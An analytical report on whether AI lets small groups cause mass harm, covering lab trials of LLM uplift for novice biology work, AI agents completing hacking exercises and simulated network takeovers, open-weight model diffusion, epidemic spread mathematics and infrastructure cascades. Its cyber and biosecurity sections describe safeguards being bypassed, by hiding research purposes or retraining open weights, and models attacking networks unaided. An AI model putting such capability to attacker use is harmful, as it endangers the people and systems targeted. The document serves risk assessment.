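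Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to large language models and the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. Between June and August 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, though nobody worked with a dangerous virus. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group they came from.

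Four of the people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that language models make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the results are also consistent with AI having no effect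 or making success somewhat less likely.

There were other signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in keeping cells alive, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Its members got further before they failed, which could matter for an attacker with more than eight weeks.

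Participants who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Nothing in the trial supports an increase as large as the elevenfold rise in capable actors in Righetti's AI scenario. The top of the researchers' interval for the whole core sequence is 2.35. But the trial did not test planning, and it left out some of the hardest parts of any real project. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, acquire supplies, hide from the police or combine the tasks into one piece of work.

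### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

AI makes a much greater difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) gave novices difficult problems to solve at a desk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions, leading experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, and the latest models alone scored 55 to 61 per cent.

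One explanation for the gap between desk and laboratory is that AI cannot supply manual skill. If that is the whole reason, better models will not help novices much. Another explanation is that the models of 2025 gave bad advice, and later models might give better advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the *Hindustan Times* that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

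In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records for a task that began with a design decision, which could be made entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as making the right choice. Only 12 of them finished the task, so practical skill appeared to be the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a design that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than 21 per cent (12 of 56).

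The 41 per cent figure may overstate the novices' ability, because those who chose a sound design were perhaps more able in other ways too. Even so, it makes poor manual skill a much less complete explanation for failure. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect future trials to find greater uplift. They base this prediction on written records, though, and no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

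### Anthropic's two thresholds

Without such a trial, much of the public evidence about newer models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

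Anthropic has reached the same verdict on its models all year, but has become less sure of it. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* placed the model above the CB-1 threshold but below CB-2, and called the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also said that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 repeated the verdict because the new model still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

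Anthropic treats its models as helpful to amateurs, although the best trial found no significant uplift. The models in the trial were about a year older, and a company that cannot rule out a danger may apply its safeguards before anyone has demonstrated it. Treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities is partly a decision about precautions, and gives no estimate of how many more people would succeed.

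These are also the developer's judgements of its own products. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, although it also hired outside testers. It has commercial reasons to describe its models as safe and perhaps other reasons to describe them as powerful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records that the company had updated its threshold for novel weapons, so verdicts from before and after the change may not be fully comparable. An outside assessment, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, used only public evidence. It notes that Anthropic relies on labour-intensive evaluations and that the newest automated CB-2 test it identified dated from May.

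The misuse Anthropic has caught so far seems to involve people who already have training. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes several cases in 2026 in which scientists hid the purpose of biological research from the company's safeguards. In one, Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. The company could not always tell weapons research from legitimate medicine, and said that its older models had been too weak to help a skilled user much. None of the biological cases involved its newer models, which are more capable.

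The evidence from biology suggests that lack of practical skill is a real barrier to small groups, but not a complete one. Aum had money but could not buy the skill it needed, and language models in mid-2025 did not give most beginners that skill either. It is unknown whether the models of late 2026 can, and their advice has improved, so the 2025 result may not apply to them. The greater worry at present is probably a person with some scientific training who needs help with one or two difficult steps, since that person already has the practical skill and can recognize bad advice. None of this evidence shows that a small group could make an agent capable of killing 15 per cent of humanity, and even success at the trial's tasks would be a long way from making one.

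### Cyberattacks without an expert

Breaking into a computer takes no manual skill, so an AI agent can do the whole job. For cyberattacks, it is therefore increasingly useful to ask whether the attacker needs to know anything at all, rather than how much AI helps a person, which is the useful question in biology.

Two studies by the research organization RAND show how quickly this changed. In the first, people tried to solve hacking exercises with chatbots from August 2025. They had eight hours, and some had a background in cybersecurity, but AI made no statistically significant difference and hardly anyone solved the harder exercises. In the second, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, a publicly available program that lets a model write and run its own code. Using models available in April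 2026, it solved every exercise, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human operator gave simple instructions that required no knowledge of hacking, and occasionally restarted a program that got stuck.

The models had improved in the meantime, but the researchers had also switched from chatbots to agents. A person using a chatbot has to understand its advice and type in the commands, whereas an agent runs a command itself, reads the error message and tries again. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from better models and how much from removing the human, though this hardly matters to an attacker.

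The exercises were short, but a real attack on an organization takes many connected steps. To test models on a longer attack, the UK's AI Security Institute built an imitation corporate network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which the Institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and made available only to selected users, was the first to finish. It completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

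Mythos Preview failed the Institute's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system. The failure was weak evidence that the model couldn't attack industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial part. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed Cooling Tower, again in three attempts out of ten.

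In both simulations, nobody watches the network, no software blocks suspicious activity, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Institute concludes that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

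An attacker that succeeds in three out of ten attempts would be less likely to get in if defenders could respond to its failures. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and the attacker can keep trying, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If half of all failed attempts alert a defender who shuts the attacker out for good, the chance of ever getting in falls to about 46 per cent, even if the attacker had planned unlimited attempts. The 30 per cent figure is uncertain, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

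In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems during tests, which showed that real networks are sometimes poorly defended too. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can already break into many computers without current security updates, or will be able to very soon. They add that such exercises ignore how AI helps defenders.

AI has already made some expert cyberattack skills available to people with no training, and the RAND result shows this with models that anyone could use. The evidence on this point is stronger than it is for biology. But the evidence that a small group could cause devastation this way is weaker, because the known tests concern single networks, and taking over a company's computers does not kill many people. Devastation would depend on how far the damage spread beyond the first victim, which these tests do not measure.

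### How capability reaches many hands

A model that only a few vetted users can reach adds little to the number of capable actors. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic gives the public the version with strict safeguards and reserves the other for people and organizations it has vetted. The number of dangerous users then depends on the vetting and safeguards, which may work poorly. In Zhang's study, about 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

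As prices fall, more people can afford a given capability, and each of them can make more attempts. Anthropic reports that in tests of programming agents, Fable 5.1 matched or beat Fable 5, released less than three months earlier, at about half the cost per task. If prices kept halving every three months, they would fall by a factor of 16 in a year, but a single comparison doesn't prove a steady trend. RAND's whole set of exercises cost less than $20, so money was already not much of an obstacle.

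Developers give up all control over open-weight models by publishing the models' numerical parameters, which lets other people run copies on their own machines. A user can retrain a copy to ignore its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw it or see what it is doing. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK institute estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months for cyber tasks.

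Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones, the institute's own simulation, in April 2026. If the institute's estimate of the average lag applied to that simulation, an open-weight model would complete it between August and November. The average may not hold for any particular skill, and the largest open-weight models need expensive computers, although people can rent those. Even so, restricting access to a new model seems to delay the spread of its capabilities by months rather than years. The number of capable actors could then rise suddenly when somebody publishes a comparable open-weight model.

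Someone with an open-weight model that can hack has most of what they need to start a cyberattack. A biological attack would still require a laboratory, materials and weeks of practice, even with an open-weight model that gives excellent advice on virology, and other people could notice any of these preparations.

### Precise and limited violence

Brian Fishman (2026) argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, an essay on autonomous weapons, that terrorists may have more use for accuracy than for scale. Fishman, who used to lead Facebook's work against terrorist groups, expects small groups to improve mainly in their ability to attack chosen targets from a distance, probably with drones. He co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers and discloses that this gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

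Armies hesitate to use autonomous weapons that might hit the wrong people or waste an expensive mission. Fishman thinks these worries restrain terrorists less, because they often attack unprotected civilians and use cheap weapons. A mediocre open-weight model may therefore be good enough for them. He also points out that many groups calibrate their violence to their political aims, which fits the evidence that most terrorists want to change the world rather than end it.

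Fishman expects attacks of this kind within a few years, but terrorists do not always adopt new tools quickly. In 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was still using old web forums when social media were about to take over. The group took about three years to switch. If terrorists are similarly slow to adopt AI, a lack of attacks so far would be only weak evidence that the tools are useless to them.

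The idea that cheap technology gives individuals more power is older than today's AI. RAND's *Toy Drones and Twitter* (2018) describes how a false story of a coup spread online after Saudi forces shot down a toy drone near the royal palace. The story was believable at first because the crown prince had recently imprisoned wealthy and influential Saudis. The commentary argues that combining technologies in this way poses the greatest danger.

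If Fishman is right, the most likely result of better AI is more assassinations and small attacks. These would be terrible for the victims, but they would bring the world noticeably closer to Bostrom's threshold only through other people's reactions. The RAND commentary gives the example of Gavrilo Princip, whose assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 set off the events that led to the First World War. Princip needed only a pistol, and the war resulted from how the great powers of Europe responded.

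## How a local outbreak becomes a pandemic

A contagious disease spreads without anyone deciding to spread it, unlike the violence that followed Princip's shots. Past epidemics are the best evidence of how often a local outbreak reaches most of the world.

### Harm that reproduces

The size of an epidemic depends less on the resources of whoever started it than on factors such as how easily the disease spreads, whom infected people meet and how soon anyone intervenes.

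The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads on average to 3 more, then 9, then 27. The tenth round of infection would contain about 59,000 new cases and the twentieth about 3.5 billion. In practice, growth slows because fewer people remain who can catch the disease. In the simplest model, where everyone mixes evenly and nobody changes their behaviour, a disease with an R of 3 eventually infects about 94 per cent of the population.

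A pandemic doesn't require an R that high. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza*, a review of published estimates, gives a median for the 1918 influenza of 1.80 in ordinary communities and 3.82 in confined places such as ships, schools and military camps. In the simple model, an R of 1.8 would infect about 73 per cent of people.

A disease can spread around the world without killing a large share of humanity. To kill 15 per cent of the world's population, a disease that infected 94 per cent of people would have to kill about one in six of those infected. According to *Pandemics Throughout History*, the influenza of 1889 had an R of about 2.1 and took only four months to travel around the world, long before passenger aircraft. But it killed fewer than three in every thousand people who fell ill, about a million people in all.

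### Most introductions die out

R describes the growth of a large epidemic fairly well, but chance matters more at the start, when there are only a few cases. Epidemiologists model this stage as a branching process. It begins with one infected person, who infects a random number of people. Each of them infects a random number of others, and so on until the chain dies out or the outbreak becomes large.

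Let q be the probability that a chain started by one person eventually dies out. If that person infects n people, all n of their chains have to die out too, which has probability qⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

q = p₀ + p₁q + p₂q² + p₃q³ + …

where pₙ is the probability that a case infects exactly n people. The smallest solution between 0 and 1 is the chance of dying out. It is 1 when R is below 1, so those outbreaks always end.

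When R, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1, the chance that a chain of infection started by one case dies out depends heavily on how evenly people spread the disease. Suppose everyone is equally infectious and only luck makes the numbers differ. The number of people each case infects then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability q that the chain dies out satisfies q = e^(−R(1 − q)). With an R of 3, only 5 per cent of cases infect nobody, and the chain dies out about 6 per cent of the time.

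Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, argued that an average like R can hide very large differences between people. In the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe form of pneumonia, a few people infected many others while most infected hardly anyone. This pattern is called superspreading. To represent it, they used a negative binomial distribution, which has a second number, the dispersion k. The smaller k is, the more of the spread comes from a few cases. The equation is now

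q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The estimated k for SARS is 0.16, where a lower k means more uneven spread. If each case still infects three people on average (R = 3), about 62 per cent of cases infect nobody, and the chain of transmission dies out about 76 per cent of the time. Uneven spread therefore makes outbreaks rarer, but those that do occur must grow faster at first because the average is unchanged.

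COVID-19 also spread unevenly. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2* combined 259 studies covering 9,591 infected people. Of these, 67 per cent infected nobody else and 3 per cent infected more than five others, and the estimated k was 0.27. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* used data from early in the pandemic and put k at about 0.1. With an R of 2.5, a single introduction would die out about 70 per cent of the time if k were 0.27 and about 86 per cent of the time if it were 0.1. Neither estimate is precise. People in the 259 studies infected only 0.88 others on average, probably because many of them were isolated or living under restrictions, so k might be different in a population taking no precautions.

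These results also affect how we should count laboratory accidents. If three-quarters of escapes die out by themselves, about three would go unnoticed for every one that started an epidemic. A laboratory with a clean record may therefore have had escapes that happened to die out.

The 24 per cent chance that a SARS-like introduction takes off is close to the 20 per cent that Righetti assumes for a released virus. But the 24 per cent figure is for an outbreak that starts with one infected person. A deliberate release might infect several people at once, which would make the outbreak less likely to die out by chance.

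### One night in a Hong Kong hotel

SARS first appeared in southern China's Guangdong province in November 2002. China did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO) until 11 February 2003, according to *Moving toward a common goal via cross-sector collaboration*. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into the Hotel Metropole in Hong Kong. He stayed one night and went into hospital the next day.

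*Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity* (Braden, Dowell and colleagues, 2013) counts 20 people who caught SARS on the ninth floor, where he had stayed. The infected guests had no direct contact with him. Investigators found the virus's genetic material on the carpet outside his room and in air vents near the lifts, but none inside the other guests' rooms, so people probably caught it while walking through the corridor.

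One of the 20, a Hong Kong resident who had only come to see a friend, infected 143 people at a local hospital. A 78-year-old woman flew home to Toronto, where she infected her son before she died. The son was admitted to a hospital, and *SARS in Healthcare Facilities, Toronto and Taiwan* attributes 128 cases to the outbreak there. Other guests took the disease to Vietnam and Singapore.

Health officials needed almost four weeks to work out what had happened. *The role of the hotel industry in the response to emerging epidemics* reports that Singapore told Hong Kong on 8 March about three patients who had stayed at the hotel. The man at the centre of the Hong Kong hospital outbreak did not mention his visit until 19 March, after officials had questioned him several times. By then WHO had issued a global alert. SARS reached more than 30 countries in about 80 days, according to *How Change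 of Public Transportation Usage Reveals Fear of the SARS Virus*.

Yet SARS infected only a little over 8,000 people and killed about 800 of them, and the outbreak was over by the summer. Without a vaccine, hospitals isolated patients and protected their staff, while health officials traced and quarantined people who had been exposed. This worked largely because SARS patients were most infectious when they were already seriously ill and therefore easy to find. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues concluded that when spread is so uneven, measures aimed at the most infectious people work better than measures applied to everyone.

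Even so, control of SARS was fragile. Braden and colleagues recount that after WHO declared Toronto free of SARS on 14 May, hospitals relaxed their precautions and 79 more people fell ill. Taiwan screened arriving travellers for six weeks and seemed to have kept the disease out. Then a hospital laundry worker caught it, staff and patients were exposed, and Taiwan eventually had more than 600 cases.

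### The Daegu outbreak

South Korea confirmed 30 cases of COVID-19 in the four weeks to 17 February 2020, according to *Estimating the reproductive number and the outbreak size of COVID-19 in Korea*. Patient 31, a woman in the city of Daegu, tested positive the next day. She belonged to Shincheonji, a religious group whose members sit close together on the floor to worship, and she had attended two services while she had symptoms. *Epidemiological characteristics of a COVID-19 outbreak caused by religious activities in Daegu* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports 7,008 confirmed cases in the city by the end of June. Of these, 4,309 (61.5 per cent) were members of the group or people who had attended its services.

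One woman was the first case that doctors found in the group, but 61 people who later tested positive said their symptoms had begun before hers. Nobody knows who brought the virus into it, and the evidence does not show that she infected thousands of people.

The 61.5 per cent figure may also exaggerate the group's part in the outbreak. The city tested nearly all of the group's members, including those who felt well, and about 43 per cent of members with results by 9 March were infected. It tested other Daegu residents less thoroughly, so it probably missed more infections outside the group than inside it.

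Daegu's government closed the church and 24 related sites on the day Patient 31 tested positive. It then tried to phone all 1,001 people who had been at the two services. About 3,000 civil servants each checked on three members twice a day to make sure they stayed in quarantine. The group's leaders handed over an incomplete membership list and some members refused to be tested, but new cases fell after early March. *COVID-19 in South Korea* reports that Daegu and the neighbouring province still accounted for 84 per cent of the country's cases on 23 March, so the outbreak had remained mostly in one region.

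### Travel, delay and uneven responses

Few countries acted as quickly as South Korea, and COVID-19 had reached more than 200 countries within three months, according to *Strategies for the Prevention of the Intra-Hospital Transmission of COVID-19*. That is not much faster than the 1889 influenza, which travelled by train and steamship. Air travel may matter more for the number of infected people it brings to the same place, each of whom could start an outbreak, than for its speed.

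In the branching process, one infected traveller has a 24 per cent chance of starting a large outbreak if the disease has an R of 3 and the dispersion of SARS. If 20 arrive independently, the chance that at least one starts a large outbreak is 99.6 per cent. Halving the number of arrivals only lowers this to 93 per cent, and if border controls stop 18 of the 20, the chance is still 42 per cent. Travel restrictions therefore have to be almost complete to keep a disease out, although weaker ones may delay it.

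Late reporting gives a disease time to spread before anyone tries to stop it. If infections double every five days, a three-week delay means about 18 times as many infections. China reported COVID-19 much sooner than SARS. *Public Health Emergency and Crisis Management* says that WHO's office in China learned of the unexplained pneumonia in late December 2019, and that the Chinese authorities announced on 20 January that it was spreading between people.

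Despite this, COVID-19 became a much larger epidemic than SARS, partly because people could spread it without knowing they were ill. When investigators in Daegu interviewed the people who had tested positive, 39 per cent of the group's members and 24 per cent of the others reported no symptoms. Some would have developed symptoms later, but until then a policy of isolating people who felt ill would have missed them.

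COVID-19 did very different amounts of harm in different countries. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* estimates excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic, for 2020 and 2021 combined. The rate was highest in Bulgaria, at 521 per 100,000 people. In seven countries and territories, including Japan, New Zealand and Mongolia, fewer people died than expected. Government policy was probably part of the reason, but six of the seven are islands, which can control their borders more easily.

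A country that suppresses a disease still has to guard against its return for as long as the disease circulates elsewhere. New Zealand could keep its own COVID-19 infections close to zero, but it could not end the pandemic.

### Three pandemics against the threshold

Down To Earth's *COVID-19* (2026) reports that the most recent WHO estimate of the pandemic's toll is 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 to 2023. Governments reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease. The larger figure also includes unreported deaths from the disease and deaths that occurred because hospitals were overwhelmed.

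| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 14th century | about 140 million | 35% |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | about 50 million | about 3% |
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 22 million | 0.3% |
| Bostrom's threshold | 1.2 billion today | 15% |

COVID-19 would have had to kill more than 50 times as many people to reach Bostrom's threshold for deaths. It was also far from his economic threshold, as world output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020 and recovered the following year.

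Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza have risen over time. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* cites a 1920s estimate of 21.5 million and a 2002 estimate of about 50 million, with an upper limit of 100 million. Poor records explain part of the uncertainty. In Japan, estimates based on death registers were fewer than half a million, but Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts and estimated a loss of about two million. Even 100 million deaths would have been only about 5.5 per cent of the world's population at the time.

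The Black Death may be the only event in recorded history to have crossed the threshold, measured by the share of people killed. The world had roughly 400 million people at the time, so 60 million deaths would have been enough. *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (Corral, 2020) analyses a data set that attributes about 140 million deaths to the Black Death.

This estimate is much less certain than the others. *The Natural and Clinical History of Plague* cites figures for Europe from 25 million to more than 50 million deaths. If Europe lost 50 million people, about 90 million must have died elsewhere to reach the worldwide total. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* examined pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands for signs of abandoned farmland. The plague appears to have devastated some regions but had little or no effect on others, so historians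 may overestimate the total if they assume that the best-documented places were typical.

### How often very large epidemics happen

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million, and the Black Death accounted for more than a third of all deaths.

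"Tail risk of contagious diseases" describes the death tolls of past epidemics with a power law, in which the probability that an epidemic kills more than x people is proportional to x^(−α). The paper estimates that α is about 0.62. At that value, a death toll ten times as high is only about four times as rare, so larger epidemics contribute more to the expected number of deaths than smaller ones. If this pattern had no upper limit, the average death toll would be infinite, but an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. After correcting for this limit, the paper estimates that epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record.

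Cirillo and Taleb argue that it is a mistake to compare deaths in a pandemic with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders. The number of people who die in falls changes little from year to year because one fall does not cause another. Infections spread, so a century with few pandemic deaths is poor evidence about how bad the worst pandemic could be.

Small differences in growth rate can produce these enormous differences in size, as Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*. Suppose an epidemic that grows at rate r for time t reaches size e^(rt), and the probability that the growth rate exceeds r falls as e^(−λr). The probability that the epidemic's size exceeds x is then x^(−λ/t), which is a power law. The longer epidemics grow unchecked, the smaller the exponent λ/t and the more likely very large epidemics become.

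Corral reanalysed the 72 epidemics and found that the evidence for a power law was inconclusive. A log-normal distribution, which has a finite average, fitted the data equally well. Corral also generated artificial data from the log-normal distribution and could not distinguish them from the historical record using Cirillo and Taleb's methods.

The power law and the log-normal curve give similar results at Bostrom's threshold, the death of over 15 per cent of humanity. Corral fits both curves to deaths as a share of the world's population. If we exclude the impossible cases, in which deaths exceed that population, about one epidemic in 60 passes the threshold under either curve. Cirillo and Taleb's practical advice does not depend on the power law either, because the mean death toll is still several hundred times the median under the log-normal curve that Corral fits to the number of deaths.

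Missing data are a more serious problem. The list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years since 2000. It presumably omits many medieval epidemics. If one epidemic in 60 is devastating, a devastating one would occur about every 600 years at the rate recorded for 1485 to 2000, or every 120 years at the rate since 2000. The shorter interval is probably misleading, because modern records include many small outbreaks that earlier records would have missed.

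*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used a larger collection of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It left out later epidemics because vaccines and effective treatments had changed how epidemics ended. Intensity, the share of the world's population killed per year, also followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.71.

"Intensity and Frequency of Extreme Novel Epidemics" lets the rate of new epidemics vary over time, since it has changed as much as ninefold. At the recent rate, the paper estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur about once every 400 years, compared with once every 91 years around 1918. One as intense as COVID-19 would occur every 59 years. But controls kept COVID-19's death rate down, perhaps by a factor of eight in some countries. If COVID-19 had been eight times as intense everywhere, an epidemic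 like it would be expected every 209 years, which gives a 38 per cent chance of one in a 100-year lifetime. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which is possible in the coming decades according to the paper, the chance would be 76 per cent.

Extending their curve to an epidemic that kills 15 per cent of humanity in a single year gives an interval of about 4,000 years. The interval from Corral's data is much shorter, at 600 years, partly because it includes plagues whose deaths were spread over two decades, which this estimate excludes. In a conference summary, Marani and colleagues estimated an interval of under 12,000 years between pandemics that would kill most of the world's people, if a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive. Both figures are speculative, since an epidemic that killed 15 per cent of humanity in a year would be about 26 times as intense as the 1918 influenza,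 the most intense event in their data.

### Natural and engineered pathogens

These intervals are for diseases that nobody released on purpose. The most likely exception among past pandemics is the 1977 influenza, which probably came from a frozen laboratory sample, and scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. The historical record is good evidence that a disease can spread from one place to the whole world, but it tells us very little about how often people would start a pandemic or how deadly a pathogen they could make.

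One reason for optimism is that evolution favours pathogens that spread, and killing people does not usually help them spread. A patient who dies quickly or is too ill to leave home meets fewer people. If the trade-off between deadliness and contagiousness is strict, an engineered pathogen could not be both very deadly and very contagious, and it might become milder as it evolved.

However, the trade-off has not always protected people. Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it and still spread for centuries. In 1918 the first wave of influenza was fairly mild and the second killed tens of millions, so a virus does not reliably become milder as it spreads. Even a virus that does become milder could change too late to help the people infected in the first few months.

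A pathogen's deadliness also depends on the people who catch it. *The influenza of 1918* (Humphreys, 2018) uses the American military's experience to examine what made people vulnerable to the virus and to the bacterial pneumonia that often followed. Modern antibiotics could have saved some of the patients with pneumonia. People are also likely to take stronger precautions against a disease that visibly kills many of its victims, as they did with SARS, which would lower R even before a vaccine was available.

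Scientists disagree about how far deliberate design could overcome these limits. Natural pandemics on the scale of the Black Death are rare, which suggests that the necessary combination of properties rarely arises by chance. Someone who understood the biology might search for that combination more efficiently, as Nielsen argues about dangerous technologies in general. But laboratory work can't fully predict how a new pathogen would spread through a human population, so even a skilled attacker would be very uncertain of the result.

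## How a local failure spreads through connected systems

Power cuts, computer failures and shortages spread when one part of a system stops working and the parts that rely on it stop too. This chain of failures is called a cascade. Apart from contagion, cascades are the main way a small group's act could reach most of the world without further effort by the group.

### When each failure causes more

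In a cascade, a part fails, its load or function shifts to other parts, and some of those fail in turn. Suppose ten power lines supply a city, and each can carry 100 units. If each carries 80 and one fails, the other nine carry about 89 each and the city keeps its power. With modestly less spare capacity, the same fault can cause a blackout. If each line carries 92, the other nine would have to carry about 102 each, which exceeds their limit.

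Let m be the average number of further failures that each failure causes. One initial failure leads to m failures in the next round, m² in the round after that, and so on. When m is below 1, the expected total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

If each failure causes an average of m further failures, the average total, including the first failure, is 2 when m is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. A rise in m of only 0.09, from 0.9 to 0.99, therefore leads to ten times as many failures on average. When m is above 1, some cascades still die out by chance, as some disease outbreaks do when each case infects more than one other person on average, but the rest continue until few parts are left to fail.

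Dobson, Carrington and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data*, measured m for a large North American electricity company. They used 14 years of records, covering 10,942 unplanned line outages, and counted outages less than an hour apart as one cascade. Of the 6,687 cascades, 84 per cent stopped after the first round. Each outage led to 0.28 more on average (m = 0.28), so a single initial outage resulted in about 1.4 outages in total, including the first.

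In cascades involving bad weather, m was 0.55, compared with 0.13 in the others. Some of that gap is probably spurious, because a storm can bring down several lines separately within an hour. But m probably does rise when the grid is under strain, because cascades of ten or more outages made up 0.7 per cent of the total, more than a constant m of 0.28 would be likely to produce.

The first failures were also correlated. About 8 per cent of the cascades began with two lines failing within about a minute of each other, compared with the fewer than 0.2 per cent expected if lines failed independently. More than half of these pairs were neighbouring lines, which suggests that faults in shared equipment disconnected both.

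Companies may not push m much lower because spare capacity is expensive. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) discusses a conjecture that grids drift towards an m of 1, where blackouts come in every size and very large ones are rare but not negligible. Companies want to avoid the enormous blackouts that occur when m is above 1, but they accept smaller ones to save money. An average of 0.28 is far below 1, so if the conjecture is right, it must apply to the worst days rather than ordinary ones.

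### Thresholds and interdependence

The formula treats every failure alike, but a part may survive the loss of one neighbour and fail when it loses a second. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studied networks in which a part fails once a certain fraction of its neighbours has failed. If that fraction is 18 per cent, one failed neighbour brings down a part with five neighbours, but not a part with six. Watts calls parts that a single neighbour can bring down "vulnerable". A small shock can spread across the whole network only if enough vulnerable parts are linked to one another.

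In Watts's simulations, when each part failed once 18 per cent of its neighbours had failed, a local failure could cascade through the network only if parts had between about one and six neighbours on average. With fewer links, the network was too fragmented for the failure to spread. With more, most parts had too many neighbours for one failure to matter. Extra links can therefore make a cascade less likely, whereas *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) shows that more contacts per person make an epidemic easier to start.

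The most worrying networks in the model are those just inside the upper limit. In one set of 1,000 trials near that limit, 999 shocks died out almost at once and one spread through the entire network. That shock looked no different from the others beforehand. An engineer who had seen only the other 999 could reasonably have concluded that the network was safe.

In some networks, a few parts have far more links than the rest. Random shocks are less likely to spread through these networks, but a shock to one of the best-connected parts is much more likely to spread. An attacker can target those parts, so a network's record of surviving accidents is weak evidence that it would survive sabotage.

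Watts assumes a sparse network with random links, a very small initial shock and no repairs. Real systems depart from all of these assumptions. His limits on when large cascades can occur are also less sharp in finite networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) finds large cascades in simulations where the theory predicts none, because two failed parts sometimes share a neighbour and together cause it to fail.

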